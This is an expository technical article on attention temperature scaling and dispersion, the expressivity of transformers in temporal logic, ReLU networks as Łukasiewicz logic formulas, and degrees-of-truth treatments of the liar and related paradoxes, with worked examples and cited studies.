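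The candidates in SET are pairs of cards, and 364 cards give 66,066 pairs. Many logical rules also need a pair. To conclude that Ann is Carl's grandparent, a reasoner must find two facts about the same person, one saying that this person is Ann's child and the other that this person is Carl's parent. Mohsenvand calls this a join, as opposed to a lookup, which scores items individually. Since n items give about n²/2 pairs, and ln n² is 2 ln n, a join needs roughly twice the margin of a lookup. The harder problem is that ordinary attention scores single items, so earlier layers must combine the two facts.

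The logarithmic rule assumes that the gap between the top score and its rivals stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) instead count N(g), the number of items, including the top one, whose scores are within g of the top. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of ln N(g) / g over all g above zero. If all n − 1 rivals are the same distance g below the top, this gives (ln n)/g, as before. If rivals' scores cluster near the top, the critical inverse temperature can grow much faster. In maximum retrieval, with scores proportional to priorities, the nearest rival is about 1/n below the top, so the inverse temperature has to grow roughly in proportion to n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives another power law, n^(2/(d−1)), for random tokens in d dimensions.

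The count may explain why published methods disagree. Alibaba's Qwen language models and the SSMax method scale the scores by log n, while the YaRN method in effect scales them by (log n)². Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent of log n in Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window, and predictions were best with exponents of about 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model trained from scratch with a learned temperature at each position, the best-fitting exponent was 0.4 to 0.5. Exponents estimated from the attention scores alone fell on the same side of 1 as these values in every case. So there is no single correct formula for the temperature.

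Too low a temperature, which means scaling the attention scores up too much, can also stop tokens from exchanging information. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which too much scaling makes attention leave each token as it was, so no information passes between positions. Too little scaling makes all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction. The boundary between the two outcomes is at log n.

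### What the dispersion proof assumes

The proof requires a fixed temperature and bounded scores. The right item can keep its attention weight as n grows if the temperature falls fast enough, or if the temperature is fixed but the scores can grow without limit. In practice, large scores require large network weights or long vectors. Veličković and colleagues warn that large network weights encourage overfitting, and many transformers rescale their vectors to a standard size just before computing the scores.

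The finite vocabulary matters only because it bounds the scores, so an infinite one does not by itself prevent dispersion. In maximum retrieval, the priorities could be any real numbers between 0 and 1, and the weights still dispersed because that range is bounded. Dropping the finite-vocabulary assumption helps only if some inputs can grow without bound, such as a position number that increases with the length of the text.

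Another option is to replace softmax. Sparsemax, a member of the α-entmax family, subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the resulting weights sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it subtracts 1 and returns weights of exactly 1, 0 and 0. An item whose score is at least 1 higher than every other score gets all the weight, however many items there are. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that a version of α-entmax with learned scaling consistently outperforms SSMax.

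Limiting the number of items that enter the softmax works too. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to dispersion. Besides scaling by log n, its remedies include selecting the relevant documents first and applying attention only to those.

### Simulating hard attention

One sharp look-up is not enough for a proof, since the next step has to use its result. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, asked when a softmax transformer can reproduce whole computations that use hard attention. They start from a lemma that Michael Hahn published in 2020. It concerns softmax transformers with these properties:

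- The weights and the temperature are the same for every input length.
- The layers that process each position separately can magnify a difference only by a limited factor.
- The position embeddings, which tell the network where each token stands, are bounded.

In such a transformer, changing one input symbol changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. With hard attention, the same change can switch an output from 0 to 1. If a softmax layer produces two truth values that differ by only 1/n, a later layer built for values near 0 and 1 can't use them.

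The simulations of Yang and colleagues therefore use either a temperature that falls with n or position embeddings that grow with n. They combine this with a rounding step made of two ReLUs:

f(x) = 2 · relu(x − 1/4) − 2 · relu(x − 3/4)

This returns exactly 0 when x is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 when x is at least 3/4. Rounding removes any look-up error below 1/4, so errors that small don't accumulate from layer to layer.

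Their construction for reading the previous position shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose an odd position i must read position i − 1. Hard attention can give all even positions the same top score and choose the latest. Softmax has no rule for ties, so the construction adds a small bonus for later positions and sets the temperature to 1/n, which magnifies it. Divided by the temperature, the score of position j is

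3n · (−1)^j + 3j

Positions after i are masked. Each step back to an earlier even position lowers this value by 6, and every odd position trails by at least 6n − 3. Position i − 1 therefore gets more than 99.7% of the weight at every length. Its margin over the second-highest position doesn't have to grow with n, because lower-ranked positions fall further and further behind. However, the spread divided by the temperature grows in proportion to n, which cannot happen under the dispersion lemma's conditions of bounded scores and a fixed temperature.

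For general networks, Yang and colleagues consider average-hard attention, which splits the attention weight equally among the positions tied for the top score. Let γ be the gap between the top score and the next distinct score. If the input values are bounded, softmax attention with the same network weights approximates the whole computation when the inverse temperature grows like (1/γ) · log(n/γ). If the gap is constant, this is again growth like log n. In published constructions the gap often shrinks like 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n³, so the temperature has to fall much faster.

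These constructions assume exact real arithmetic. The construction for the previous position uses the fraction i/n to tell positions apart, but the standard 16-bit floating-point format doesn't have a separate value for every position once there are more than about 2,048.

### Which logics transformers recognise

Linear temporal logic can describe exactly what some fixed-precision transformers compute. Its formulas combine statements about single symbols, such as "the symbol here is *a*", with connectives and operators such as "at some earlier position" and "since". These descriptions apply to transformers that answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. The transformers in the first three rows of the table have no position embeddings, and each position can attend only to earlier ones.

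| Attention | Precision | Logic | Can it test the last symbol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, ties go to the latest position | Fixed | All of linear temporal logic | Yes |
| Hard, ties go to the earliest position | Fixed | Only "at some earlier position" | No |
| Softmax | Fixed | Only "at some earlier position" | No |
| Softmax | Grows like log n | At most first-order logic with "for more than half of the positions" | Not excluded |

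Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, showed how much it matters which of several tied positions a head selects. When all positions have equal scores, a head that selects the latest reads the symbol just before the current one, while a head that selects the earliest reads the first symbol of the text, however long the text is. Hard attention that selects the earliest tied position has exactly the expressive power that Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved for softmax.

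The missing ability matters when facts change. If a text reports that a valve opened, closed and opened again, a formula that uses only "at some earlier position" can express that the valve closed at some point, but it can't in general identify the most recent report. These transformers correspond to automata that never return to a state they have left, but tracking the valve requires moving back and forth between open and closed. Jerad and colleagues suggest that position embeddings which favour recent tokens partly make up for this.

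Li and Cotterell trained transformers on twelve formal languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. At least one of fifteen runs was perfect on each of the five languages that the logic can express. No run was perfect on any of the other seven, which include parity, and the best accuracies on those ranged from 52% to 90%. Recurrent networks had perfect runs on all twelve. These results fit the theorem but don't confirm its mechanism. The proof relies on tiny attention weights being rounded to zero, and the test strings were too short for that to happen, so something else, perhaps the training, must have caused the failures.

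The result also depends on the arithmetic and the design of the attention heads. According to *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026), "sharp" soft attention is limited to the languages in the third row, but the proved upper limit for full floating-point softmax is the larger class in the first row. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves that heads restricted to the last k positions correspond to operators for looking back up to k steps, so adding such heads makes the last symbol available. The limit in the fourth row is Merrill and Sabharwal's result, which *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists among the known bounds.

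*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with trained transformers, and no theory matched all the results. Theories based on hard attention predict that transformers can't decide whether most bits in a string are 1, since a head that selects one position can't take an average. But trained transformers learned this task and remained accurate on longer strings. A theory that treats attention as plain averaging predicts difficulty with repeated look-ups, in which each result determines where to look next, but small transformers learned those too. Softmax attention can both average over positions and select one, while each simplification captures only one of these abilities.

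Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Predictions that a task is easy often rest on hand-constructed weights that training may never reach. Even a correct prediction that a task is hard can have the wrong explanation. On parity, for example, the transformers failed to fit even their training data, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that the problem lies in optimisation rather than in what the network can represent.

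## ReLU networks as formulas of Łukasiewicz logic

The proofs about gates and attention concern networks that imitate two-valued logic. Many ReLU networks also correspond exactly to formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1. If a ReLU network's weights and biases are all integers, and it maps inputs between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1, then there is a Łukasiewicz formula whose truth value equals the network's output at every input.

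### McNaughton's theorem

The Łukasiewicz connectives are max(0, x + y − 1) for "and", min(1, x + y) for "or" and 1 − x for "not". Each is continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients. Formulas are built by nesting these connectives, and nesting preserves both properties, so the truth function of every formula has them too.

Robert McNaughton proved the harder converse in 1951. In the version given by Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, the theorem concerns functions f that assign a number between 0 and 1 to each point of the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Some formula has f as its truth function exactly when two conditions hold:

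- f is continuous, and
- there are finitely many linear functions m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, all with whole-number coefficients, such that f equals one of them at each point of the cube.

This excludes x/2 and the constant 1/2, which need fractions, and the product x · y, which is not piecewise linear. It also excludes the sigmoid and softmax, so the correspondence with networks covers only ReLUs and clipped linear functions.

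Zhang and Bölcskei proved that ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases, if they map the cube into [0, 1], compute exactly the functions in McNaughton's theorem. Going from formulas to networks is easy, because each connective needs at most one ReLU:

- x and y = relu(x + y − 1)
- x or y = 1 − relu(1 − x − y)
- not x = 1 − x

A clipped-line neuron is even closer to the logic, since clip(x + y − 1) is "and" and clip(x + y) is "or".

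### One network translated both ways

The two-ReLU network for exclusive or, relu(x + y) − 2 · relu(x + y − 1), has whole-number weights, so it must have a formula. The method of Zhang and Bölcskei starts by replacing ReLUs with clipped lines. The sum x + y is at most 2, and up to that point relu(z) equals clip(z) + clip(z − 1). The other ReLU never exceeds 1, so it equals clip(x + y − 1). After collecting terms, the network is

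clip(x + y) − clip(x + y − 1)

The next step translates each neuron. The two clipped lines are "x or y" and "x and y", and an output neuron that computes clip(a − b) is "a and not b". Substituting the inner formulas into the outer one gives

(x or y) and not (x and y)

This is the textbook definition of exclusive or, although nobody told the method what the network was for.

| x, y | x or y | x and y | Value of the formula | Output of the network |
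|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In the last row, the exclusive or of two half-true sentences is completely true. This would be impossible in classical logic, where the exclusive or of two sentences with the same truth value is always false.

To go back from the formula to a network, we replace each connective with its ReLU version:

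relu(1 − relu(1 − x − y) − relu(x + y − 1))

At (0.7, 0.6) this gives 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7, as before. The new network computes the same function as the original, but it has three ReLUs in two layers instead of two in one layer.

Neurons with larger weights need one more rule. If x has a weight of at least 1 in the sum f, let g be f − x. Then

clip(f) = (clip(g) or x) and clip(g + 1)

Applying the rule repeatedly reduces every weight to zero, after a change of sign for negative weights. For example, clip(2x + y − 1) becomes "((x and y) or x) and (x or y)". That formula is equivalent to x in classical logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic, where its value at x = 0.5 and y = 0.3 is 0.3.

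### Fractional weights and crisp answers

Training rarely produces whole numbers. Rational Łukasiewicz logic handles fractions by adding operations that divide a truth value by 2, 3, 4 and so on. If a neuron's weights and bias have the common denominator s, the translation relies on the identity

s · clip(z) = clip(sz) + clip(sz − 1) + … + clip(sz − s + 1)

This replaces the neuron with s neurons that have whole-number weights. The formula divides each neuron's truth value by s and joins the results with "or".

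The number of neurons can become very large. 32-bit floating point represents the weight 0.1 as 13,421,773/134,217,728, so the identity would split a neuron with that weight into at least 134 million neurons. A further extension of the logic avoids the splitting by allowing multiplication by any real number from 0 to 1. In that logic, clip(x/√2 − 2y) becomes "(x multiplied by 1/√2) and not (y or y)". In both cases the formula describes the network in exact arithmetic, without a computer's rounding.

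Fractional coefficients also allow crisp inputs to give non-crisp outputs. For example, the neuron clip(x/√2 − 2y) returns about 0.71 for the crisp inputs x = 1 and y = 0. This can't happen with whole-number coefficients, because f then takes a whole-number value at every corner of the cube, and the only whole numbers between 0 and 1 are 0 and 1.

A ReLU network of this kind therefore always corresponds exactly to a logical formula, but one that can take values between 0 and 1. The formula is two-valued only at crisp inputs where the function outputs 0 or 1. Rounding at 0.5 would make every output 0 or 1, but no formula of these logics can express rounding, because it is not continuous.

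The translations so far also require the inputs and the output to lie between 0 and 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) removes this restriction for ordinary ReLU networks with rational weights. It uses Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every rational truth value, and translates the network's arithmetic into connectives piece by piece instead of using McNaughton's theorem. If all the values lie between −k and k, the translation represents a value v by the truth value (k + v)/(2k).

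After this rescaling, the formula still simulates the network's arithmetic, but its truth value is no longer the network's output. With k = 10, for example, an output of 0 becomes the truth value 0.5 and an output of 1 becomes 0.55. The theorem concerns which functions the logic can express and does not limit the length of the formulas. They can be long, because the translation writes multiplication by a whole number n as a sum of n copies.

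### How long the formulas get

The rule for larger weights also makes formulas long, because each use replaces one neuron with two smaller ones. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that if the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula contains at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, a limit of over a billion for m = 30. Substituting each layer's formulas into the next layer's then multiplies the lengths.

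The length of the extracted formula also depends on the network's architecture. Setting y = x in the exclusive-or formula gives "(x or x) and not (x and x)", whose value rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Nesting this formula in itself to a depth of s gives a sawtooth with 2ˢ straight pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei compared two networks that compute this sawtooth. From a deep network that repeats the same small block s times, their method extracts a formula with 4ˢ occurrences of x. From a network with a single hidden layer, it extracts a formula whose length grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. At s = 4, the first expression equals 256 and the second about 4.3 billion.

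Even the shorter formula can be uninformative. At s = 10 it contains x more than a million times, but the sawtooth is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so on crisp inputs the formula is equivalent to "false".

Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas with 4 to 14 occurrences of a variable, built deep networks from them and extracted formulas from the networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. This result is encouraging, but each network got its structure from a short formula, and a network trained on data may have no such structure to recover.

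### When two networks compute the same function

The exclusive-or example ended with two different networks for one function. We can explain every such coincidence within the logic, because Chen Chung Chang proved in the 1950s that if two Łukasiewicz formulas have the same truth function, finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one into the other.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, extended this to networks. Their theorem excludes networks with trivial redundancy, such as a hidden neuron that is always off or duplicates another in its layer. Any two of the remaining networks compute the same function on the cube if and only if the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. The theorem holds for whole-number weights with the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, and for rational and real weights with those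 of the extended logics. Claude Shannon had used Boolean algebra in the same way to simplify switching circuits.

Researchers already knew some ways to change a ReLU network without changing its function, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. These changes stay within one layer. The axioms also cover equivalences that involve several layers. For example, these two networks have different numbers of neurons:

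- relu(3 · relu(2x − 1) − 2)
- relu(relu(4x − 3) + relu(2x − 1) − 1)

Both networks compute max(0, 6x − 5). Each one's formula joins six copies of x with "and", and only the placement of the brackets differs, so the associativity axiom is enough to turn one formula into the other.

Shortening "x and x and x and x and x and x" to x changes the function. At x = 0.9, the six copies have the value 0.4. Adding the law that "x or x" equals x to the axioms turns Łukasiewicz logic into Boolean logic, since min(1, 2x) = x holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. Simplifying an extracted formula by classical rules therefore gives a formula that is reliable only at the corners of the cube.

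Chang's theorem guarantees a finite number of steps but sets no limit on that number.

### A short translation with helper variables

*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) solves the problem of size by representing a network as one formula together with a list of side conditions, which are further formulas that must have the value 1. These conditions fix the values of helper variables, so plain Łukasiewicz logic can express fractions.

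Three conditions define the function z = x/3. The first, that c is equivalent to "not (c or c)", makes c equal to 1/3. The second, that "z or z or z" is equivalent to x, makes z equal to x/3 whenever x is below 1. At x = 1, any z of at least 1/3 satisfies the second condition, so the third, "if z then c", keeps z from exceeding 1/3. To make c equal to 1/2 instead, we can require that c is equivalent to "not c", which is the liar's equation v = 1 − v.

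Helper variables also keep formulas short when weights are large. One variable stands for a formula, the next for twice its value, the next for four times, and so on, so a weight of 1,000 needs only ten variables rather than a thousand copies of the formula.

Preto and Finger compared the new method with two older approaches. The first lists the regions of the cube on which the network is linear. Each hidden neuron can be on or off, so 35 hidden neurons and one clipped output allow about 100 billion combinations, although many correspond to empty regions. The second adapts Zhang and Bölcskei's extraction, which replaces a ReLU whose largest output is M with about M clipped neurons. Since M can double with each extra binary digit in the weights, the number of neurons can also grow exponentially.

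The new method instead divides the neuron's output by M and multiplies the next layer's weights by M, so the number of neurons stays the same. It gives each neuron's output its own variable, which later formulas use rather than repeating the neuron's whole formula. Preto and Finger proved that the running time, and so the size of the result, grows only polynomially with the length of the network's description. On random networks with up to 500 hidden neurons, their program took less than five seconds on average. The program approximates weights by fractions of limited size, so its output may describe a network with slightly different weights.

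Preto and Finger see formal verification as the main use of the translation, for instance proving that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. Even if the translation is short, the proof may be slow, because deciding whether a set of Łukasiewicz formulas can all have the value 1 is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. The translation also doesn't make the network easier to understand. Preto and Finger concede that people can't necessarily interpret large formulas, and since theirs follow the network neuron by neuron, they contain much the same information as the list of weights.

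## The liar sentence with degrees of truth

If the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", has degree of truth v, then v = 1 − v, and the only solution is 1/2. Vezerides and Kehagias (2018), in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, trace this answer to a 1979 memo by Lotfi Zadeh. Many other self-referential sentences can also be written as equations in degrees of truth, and a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that a large class of these equations have solutions.

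### From sentences to equations

To set up the equation, we assume that the sentence has degree v, work out the degree of what it asserts, and require the two to be equal. "S is true" is exactly as true as S, so its degree is v, and "S is false" has degree 1 − v. Both are cases of a more general rule from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher:

degree of "S has truth value b" = 1 − |v − b|

In an example from Campersand's *Paradox and the Philosophical Computer* (2024), a set of course slides, "Albuquerque is sunny" is true to degree 0.8. The sentence "it is half true that Albuquerque is sunny" is then off by 0.3, so it is true to degree 0.7.

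The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", gives the equation v = v, where v is its degree of truth. Every value from 0 to 1 satisfies it, and nothing favours one over another. Classical logic has the same difficulty, since we can consistently call the truth-teller either true or false.

Curry's sentence, C, is "if this sentence is true, then 1 = 2". In classical logic it yields a proof that 1 = 2. Suppose C is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is true, so 1 = 2. This shows that if C is true, then 1 = 2. That conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore 1 = 2.

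The Łukasiewicz "if x then y" is min(1, 1 − x + y), and "1 = 2" has degree 0. The equation for C is therefore v = 1 − v again, and C is half true. The classical proof fails because it uses the supposition twice. At v = 1/2, "if C, then if C then 1 = 2" has degree 1, but "if C then 1 = 2" has only degree 1/2. In Łukasiewicz logic, we can't merge two uses of an assumption into one, because "x and x" can be less true than x.

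### Why continuity guarantees a solution

Suppose a single sentence has degree of truth v, and let f(v) be the degree of truth of what it asserts. Since f(v) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(v) − v is at least 0 when v = 0 and at most 0 when v = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore equal 0 for some v. That v is a fixed point of f and a consistent truth value for the sentence. If 0 and 1 are the only values available, f can swap them, in which case it has no fixed point.

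If f has a jump, there may be no solution. With the Gödel or product conditional, C has no consistent value, because "if x then 1 = 2" has degree 1 when x is 0 and degree 0 when x is greater than 0. Those two families' own "not" has the same jump, so the liar has no consistent value under it either. Of the three families, only Łukasiewicz has a continuous conditional.

The endpoints 0 and 1 are needed too. Fuzzy logicians often model "fairly" as a square root, so the truth value v of "this sentence is fairly true" must satisfy v = √v, which holds only for 0 and 1. A logic that treated complete truth and complete falsity as unattainable would have no value for this sentence.

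For M sentences about one another, a list of M truth values between 0 and 1 is a point in an M-dimensional cube. Evaluating every sentence at those values gives a point in the same cube. If this map is continuous, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it sends at least one point to itself. At that point, the value assigned to each sentence equals the value it evaluates to.

Warrigal (2009), in *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, states the result for any number of sentences, including infinitely many, but doesn't prove it. The result follows from the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, which extends Brouwer's. With infinitely many sentences, continuity is a stricter condition. It requires that knowing finitely many of the other degrees closely enough determines each sentence's degree to within any given error.

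Yablo's paradox is an infinite list in which each sentence reads "every later sentence is false". It doesn't meet the continuity condition, because a true sentence can make an earlier one false no matter how far apart they are. A commenter on *Infinitesimally False*, a later LessWrong post, pointed out that giving every sentence the truth value 1/2 is still consistent. So continuity is sufficient for a solution but not necessary.

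### Sharper liars

A half-true liar invites a sentence that sets a higher standard. Call a sentence n-fold true to the degree that n copies of it, joined by the Łukasiewicz "and", are true. For a sentence of degree v, that is

max(0, nv − n + 1)

A sentence of degree 0.95, for example, is twofold true to degree 0.9. Now take the sentence "this sentence is not n-fold true". Its equation is

v = 1 − max(0, nv − n + 1)

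The maximum can't be 0, because v would then be 1, and a fully true sentence is n-fold true to degree 1. So v = 1 − (nv − n + 1) = n − nv, which gives

v = n/(n + 1)

The ordinary liar is the case n = 1, with value 1/2. The twofold liar has value 2/3, the threefold liar 3/4 and the hundredfold liar about 0.99. Each has exactly one consistent value. The values approach 1 without reaching it, which creates a problem once a single sentence can refer to every n.

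These sentences also show why a few extra truth values are not enough. With the values 0, 1/2 and 1, the ordinary liar has a consistent value but the twofold liar does not, since assuming its value is 0 or 1/2 makes it 1, and assuming it is 1 makes it 0. The problem remains with more values. If they are 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, the only consistent value for the k-fold liar is k/(k + 1), which is not among them. *Infinitesimally False* makes the same argument with a different strengthened liar, which denies being even half true. It has no consistent value in the three-valued logic, but its value is 1/3 when all real numbers from 0 to 1 are allowed.

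### Sentences about one another

Vezerides and Kehagias consider any finite collection of sentences that attribute truth values to one another or to themselves. Once definitions of "and", "or" and "not" are chosen, Rescher's rule turns M sentences into M equations, usually nonlinear, whose unknowns are the M truth values. If the three connectives are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution.

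They also found that giving every sentence the value 1/2 is always consistent if the sentences attribute only complete truth or complete falsity and the connectives are min, max and 1 − x. Each of these operations returns 1/2 when all its inputs are 1/2, so any combination of them does too.

One of their examples has three sentences:

- P: "Q is true and R is false"
- Q: "P is true and R is false"
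- R: "P is false"

With min for "and", P and Q can have any degree of truth as long as they have the same one, and R has 1 minus that degree. These solutions include the midpoint and the two classical solutions. With the product for "and", only the classical solutions remain, in which either P and Q are true and R is false, or the reverse.

Another example attributes intermediate values:

- P: "Q has truth value 0.9 and R has truth value 0.2"
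- Q: "P has truth value 0.8 and R has truth value 0.3"
- R: "P has truth value 0.1"

With min, the solution is 0.95 for P, 0.85 for Q and 0.15 for R. Q and R each differ by 0.05 from the value P assigns them, so both halves of P have degree 0.95, and so does P. Vezerides and Kehagias suspected from repeated runs that this is the only solution, and working through the cases confirms it.

The product gives at least two solutions. P, Q and R have degrees of about 0.68, 0.77 and 0.42 in one, and about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.95 in another. P is therefore almost completely true, mostly true or almost completely false, depending on the connective and the solution. The theorem guarantees a consistent assignment but doesn't determine which connectives are right or which solution to choose.

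Finding a solution is a separate problem, and Vezerides and Kehagias tried three algorithms. On the example with intermediate values, using min, they behaved very differently:

- The Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly replaces the equations by linear approximations and solves those, needed 7 steps.
- Gradient descent on the total inconsistency, the sum of (x − f)² over all the sentences, usually got stuck. In one run it stopped at about 0.56, 0.71 and 0.59, where small changes no longer helped but the equations did not hold.
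- The third algorithm, which they borrowed from control theory, moves each truth value a small fraction k of the way towards the value its sentence should have. It took about 130 steps.

On a harder example with four sentences, Newton–Raphson usually failed with min and max, and gradient descent was unreliable. The control algorithm reached the same solution every time, so Vezerides and Kehagias prefer it, but they tested it on only a few examples and have no general proof that it converges.

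### Re-evaluating a sentence again and again

People reasoning about the liar tend to alternate between judging it true and judging it false. Mar and Grim (1991), in *Pattern and Chaos*, model this by starting with a guess v and repeatedly replacing it with f(v). For the liar, Grim (1993), in *Self-Reference and Chaos in Fuzzy Logic*, starts at 0.3 and gets 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on. A guess of exactly 0.5 stays the same, so the liar has a consistent value, but this process never reaches it from any other starting guess.

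The control algorithm converges to 0.5 when its steps are smaller. With k = 0.1, it moves the liar sentence's degree of truth from 0.3 to 0.34 and then to 0.372, and each step reduces the distance to 0.5 by a fifth. Vezerides and Kehagias conclude that oscillation and chaos are properties of the algorithm, not of the sentences.

Under full re-evaluation, values near a fixed point move closer to it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and away from it if the slope is steeper. In the table, "very" squares a degree of truth and "fairly" takes its square root, as is usual in fuzzy logic.

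| Sentence | Next value | Consistent values | Slope there | Result of re-evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | 1 − v | 1/2 | −1 | Alternates between v and 1 − v |
| "This sentence is half as true as estimated" | 1 − v/2 | 2/3 | −0.5 | Settles at 2/3 |
| "This sentence is fairly false" | √(1 − v) | 0.618 | −0.81 | Settles at 0.618, unless it starts at 0 or 1 |
| "This sentence is very false" | (1 − v)² | 0.382 | −1.24 | Approaches alternation between 0 and 1 |
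| "This sentence is not twofold true" | 1 − max(0, 2v − 1) | 2/3 | −2 | Ends up alternating between 0 and 1 |
| "This sentence is true if and only if it is false" | 1 − \|1 − 2v\| | 0 and 2/3 | 2 and −2 | Chaotic |

Mar and Grim studied the twofold liar's function under a different wording. Applied repeatedly from 0.6, it gives 0.8, 0.4, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Every starting value except the fixed point, 2/3, ends up alternating between 1 and 0, because each step doubles the distance from 2/3 until the value drops to 1/2 or below. The sharper liars are as easy to solve as the ordinary one, but their solutions are harder to reach by re-evaluation because the slope at the n-fold liar's fixed point is −n.

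The last sentence in the table is Mar and Grim's chaotic liar, "this sentence is as true as it is estimated to be false". If its estimated truth is v, its estimated falsehood is 1 − v, and the two differ by |1 − 2v|. By Rescher's rule, the new estimate is 1 − |1 − 2v|, which equals 2v up to v = 1/2 and 2(1 − v) above that. Mathematicians call this function the tent map because its graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0.

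Small differences therefore double at nearly every step. Mar and Grim compared the sequences starting from 0.314 and 0.3141. After ten steps the values were 0.464 and 0.3616, and after twelve they were 0.144 and 0.5536. Some starting values lead to repeating cycles, which can have any length. From 0.3, the sequence goes to 0.6 and 0.8, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. But every starting value has another arbitrarily close to it whose sequence eventually moves far away from its own.

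Rounding error can move a computed value away from a fixed point, even when the calculation starts there. When Campersand started the chaotic liar at 2/3, the printed value did not change for 29 steps. But the computer had stored 2/3 with a tiny rounding error, and by step 54 the value was 0, where it stayed. Each doubling removes one of the binary digits the computer uses to store the number, until none are left. Mar and Grim had to add small random amounts to their calculations to show the chaos on a screen.

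Chaotic re-evaluation is not a sign of paradox. The chaotic liar, "this sentence is true if and only if it is false", has 0 as one of its consistent values, and it is also false in classical logic. The ordinary liar has no classical value, yet re-evaluating it only alternates between two numbers.

Mar and Grim also used the chaotic liar to prove that no consistent system of real arithmetic strong enough for number theory can define which of its expressions describe chaotic functions. If a system could, a liar-like construction would give a function that is constant if the system classifies it as chaotic and follows the tent map otherwise, so either classification would be wrong. Neither Mar and Grim's paper nor Grim's later one offers degrees of truth as a solution to the liar. Grim expected fuzzy logic to be as vulnerable to strengthened liars as earlier proposals were.

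### What a value of one half is worth

Warrigal offers degrees of truth as a solution. The post rejects the alternative, Alfred Tarski's hierarchy, which sorts sentences into levels and allows each sentence to refer only to the truth of sentences on lower levels. Warrigal finds this unnatural because English sentences can refer to themselves, and prefers to ban only sentences whose truth value jumps.

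One commenter asked whether nearly every sentence would end up with the value 1/2, comparing the proposal to a common method for hard optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. Allowing the variables to take fractional values makes the problem easy, but many may then come out as 1/2, which doesn't show whether the answer is yes or no.

Warrigal conceded part of this. With min, max and 1 − x, giving every sentence in a collection the value 1/2 is always consistent if none of them has a value that we can work out independently of the others. This is the midpoint solution from Vezerides and Kehagias's proof. In defence, Warrigal argued that sentences which do form a hierarchy still get sensible values. For example, if snow is white, "snow is white" and "it is true that snow is white" both have degree 1.

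The objection is strongest if we look at a single solution, because the value 1/2 is consistent for both the liar and the truth-teller. Their full sets of solutions differ, since 1/2 is the liar's only solution but every degree of truth is a solution for the truth-teller. The sharper liars also show that 1/2 is not always a solution once the language includes the Łukasiewicz "and".

Another objection starts from Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which assigns values in stages. At first, only sentences that don't mention truth have values. "S is true" then gets a value once S has one, and the process continues until a further stage changes nothing. The result is the least fixed point, in which neither the liar nor the truth-teller has a value. Other fixed points give the truth-teller a value, but none gives one to the liar.

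The commenter argued that the sentences of degree 0 or 1 in the fuzzy theory form one of Kripke's fixed points, though not the least one. Ordinary mathematical reasoning is then safe, but the intermediate degrees seem to add nothing useful to it. The claim about fixed points is correct for min, max and 1 − x. For example, min(x, y) is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and 0 only if at least one is 0, so the exact values of the intermediate degrees never affect which sentences are crisp.

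With the Łukasiewicz connectives, if L is the liar sentence, "L and L" has degree 0 and "if L then L" has degree 1, whereas in Kripke's theory neither has a truth value. More importantly, "L is true if and only if L" has degree 1, because both sides have the same degree. The principle that "S is true" holds exactly when S does therefore holds for every sentence, including the liar, although it leads to contradiction in classical logic. In Kripke's theory, the liar's instance of this principle has no truth value.

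The philosopher Hartry Field counts this as an advantage over Kripke's theory. In a passage from his *Saving Truth from Paradox*, quoted in *Infinitesimally False*, he calls the Łukasiewicz theory in some ways the most successful considered so far, provided the language has no quantifiers such as "every" and "some".

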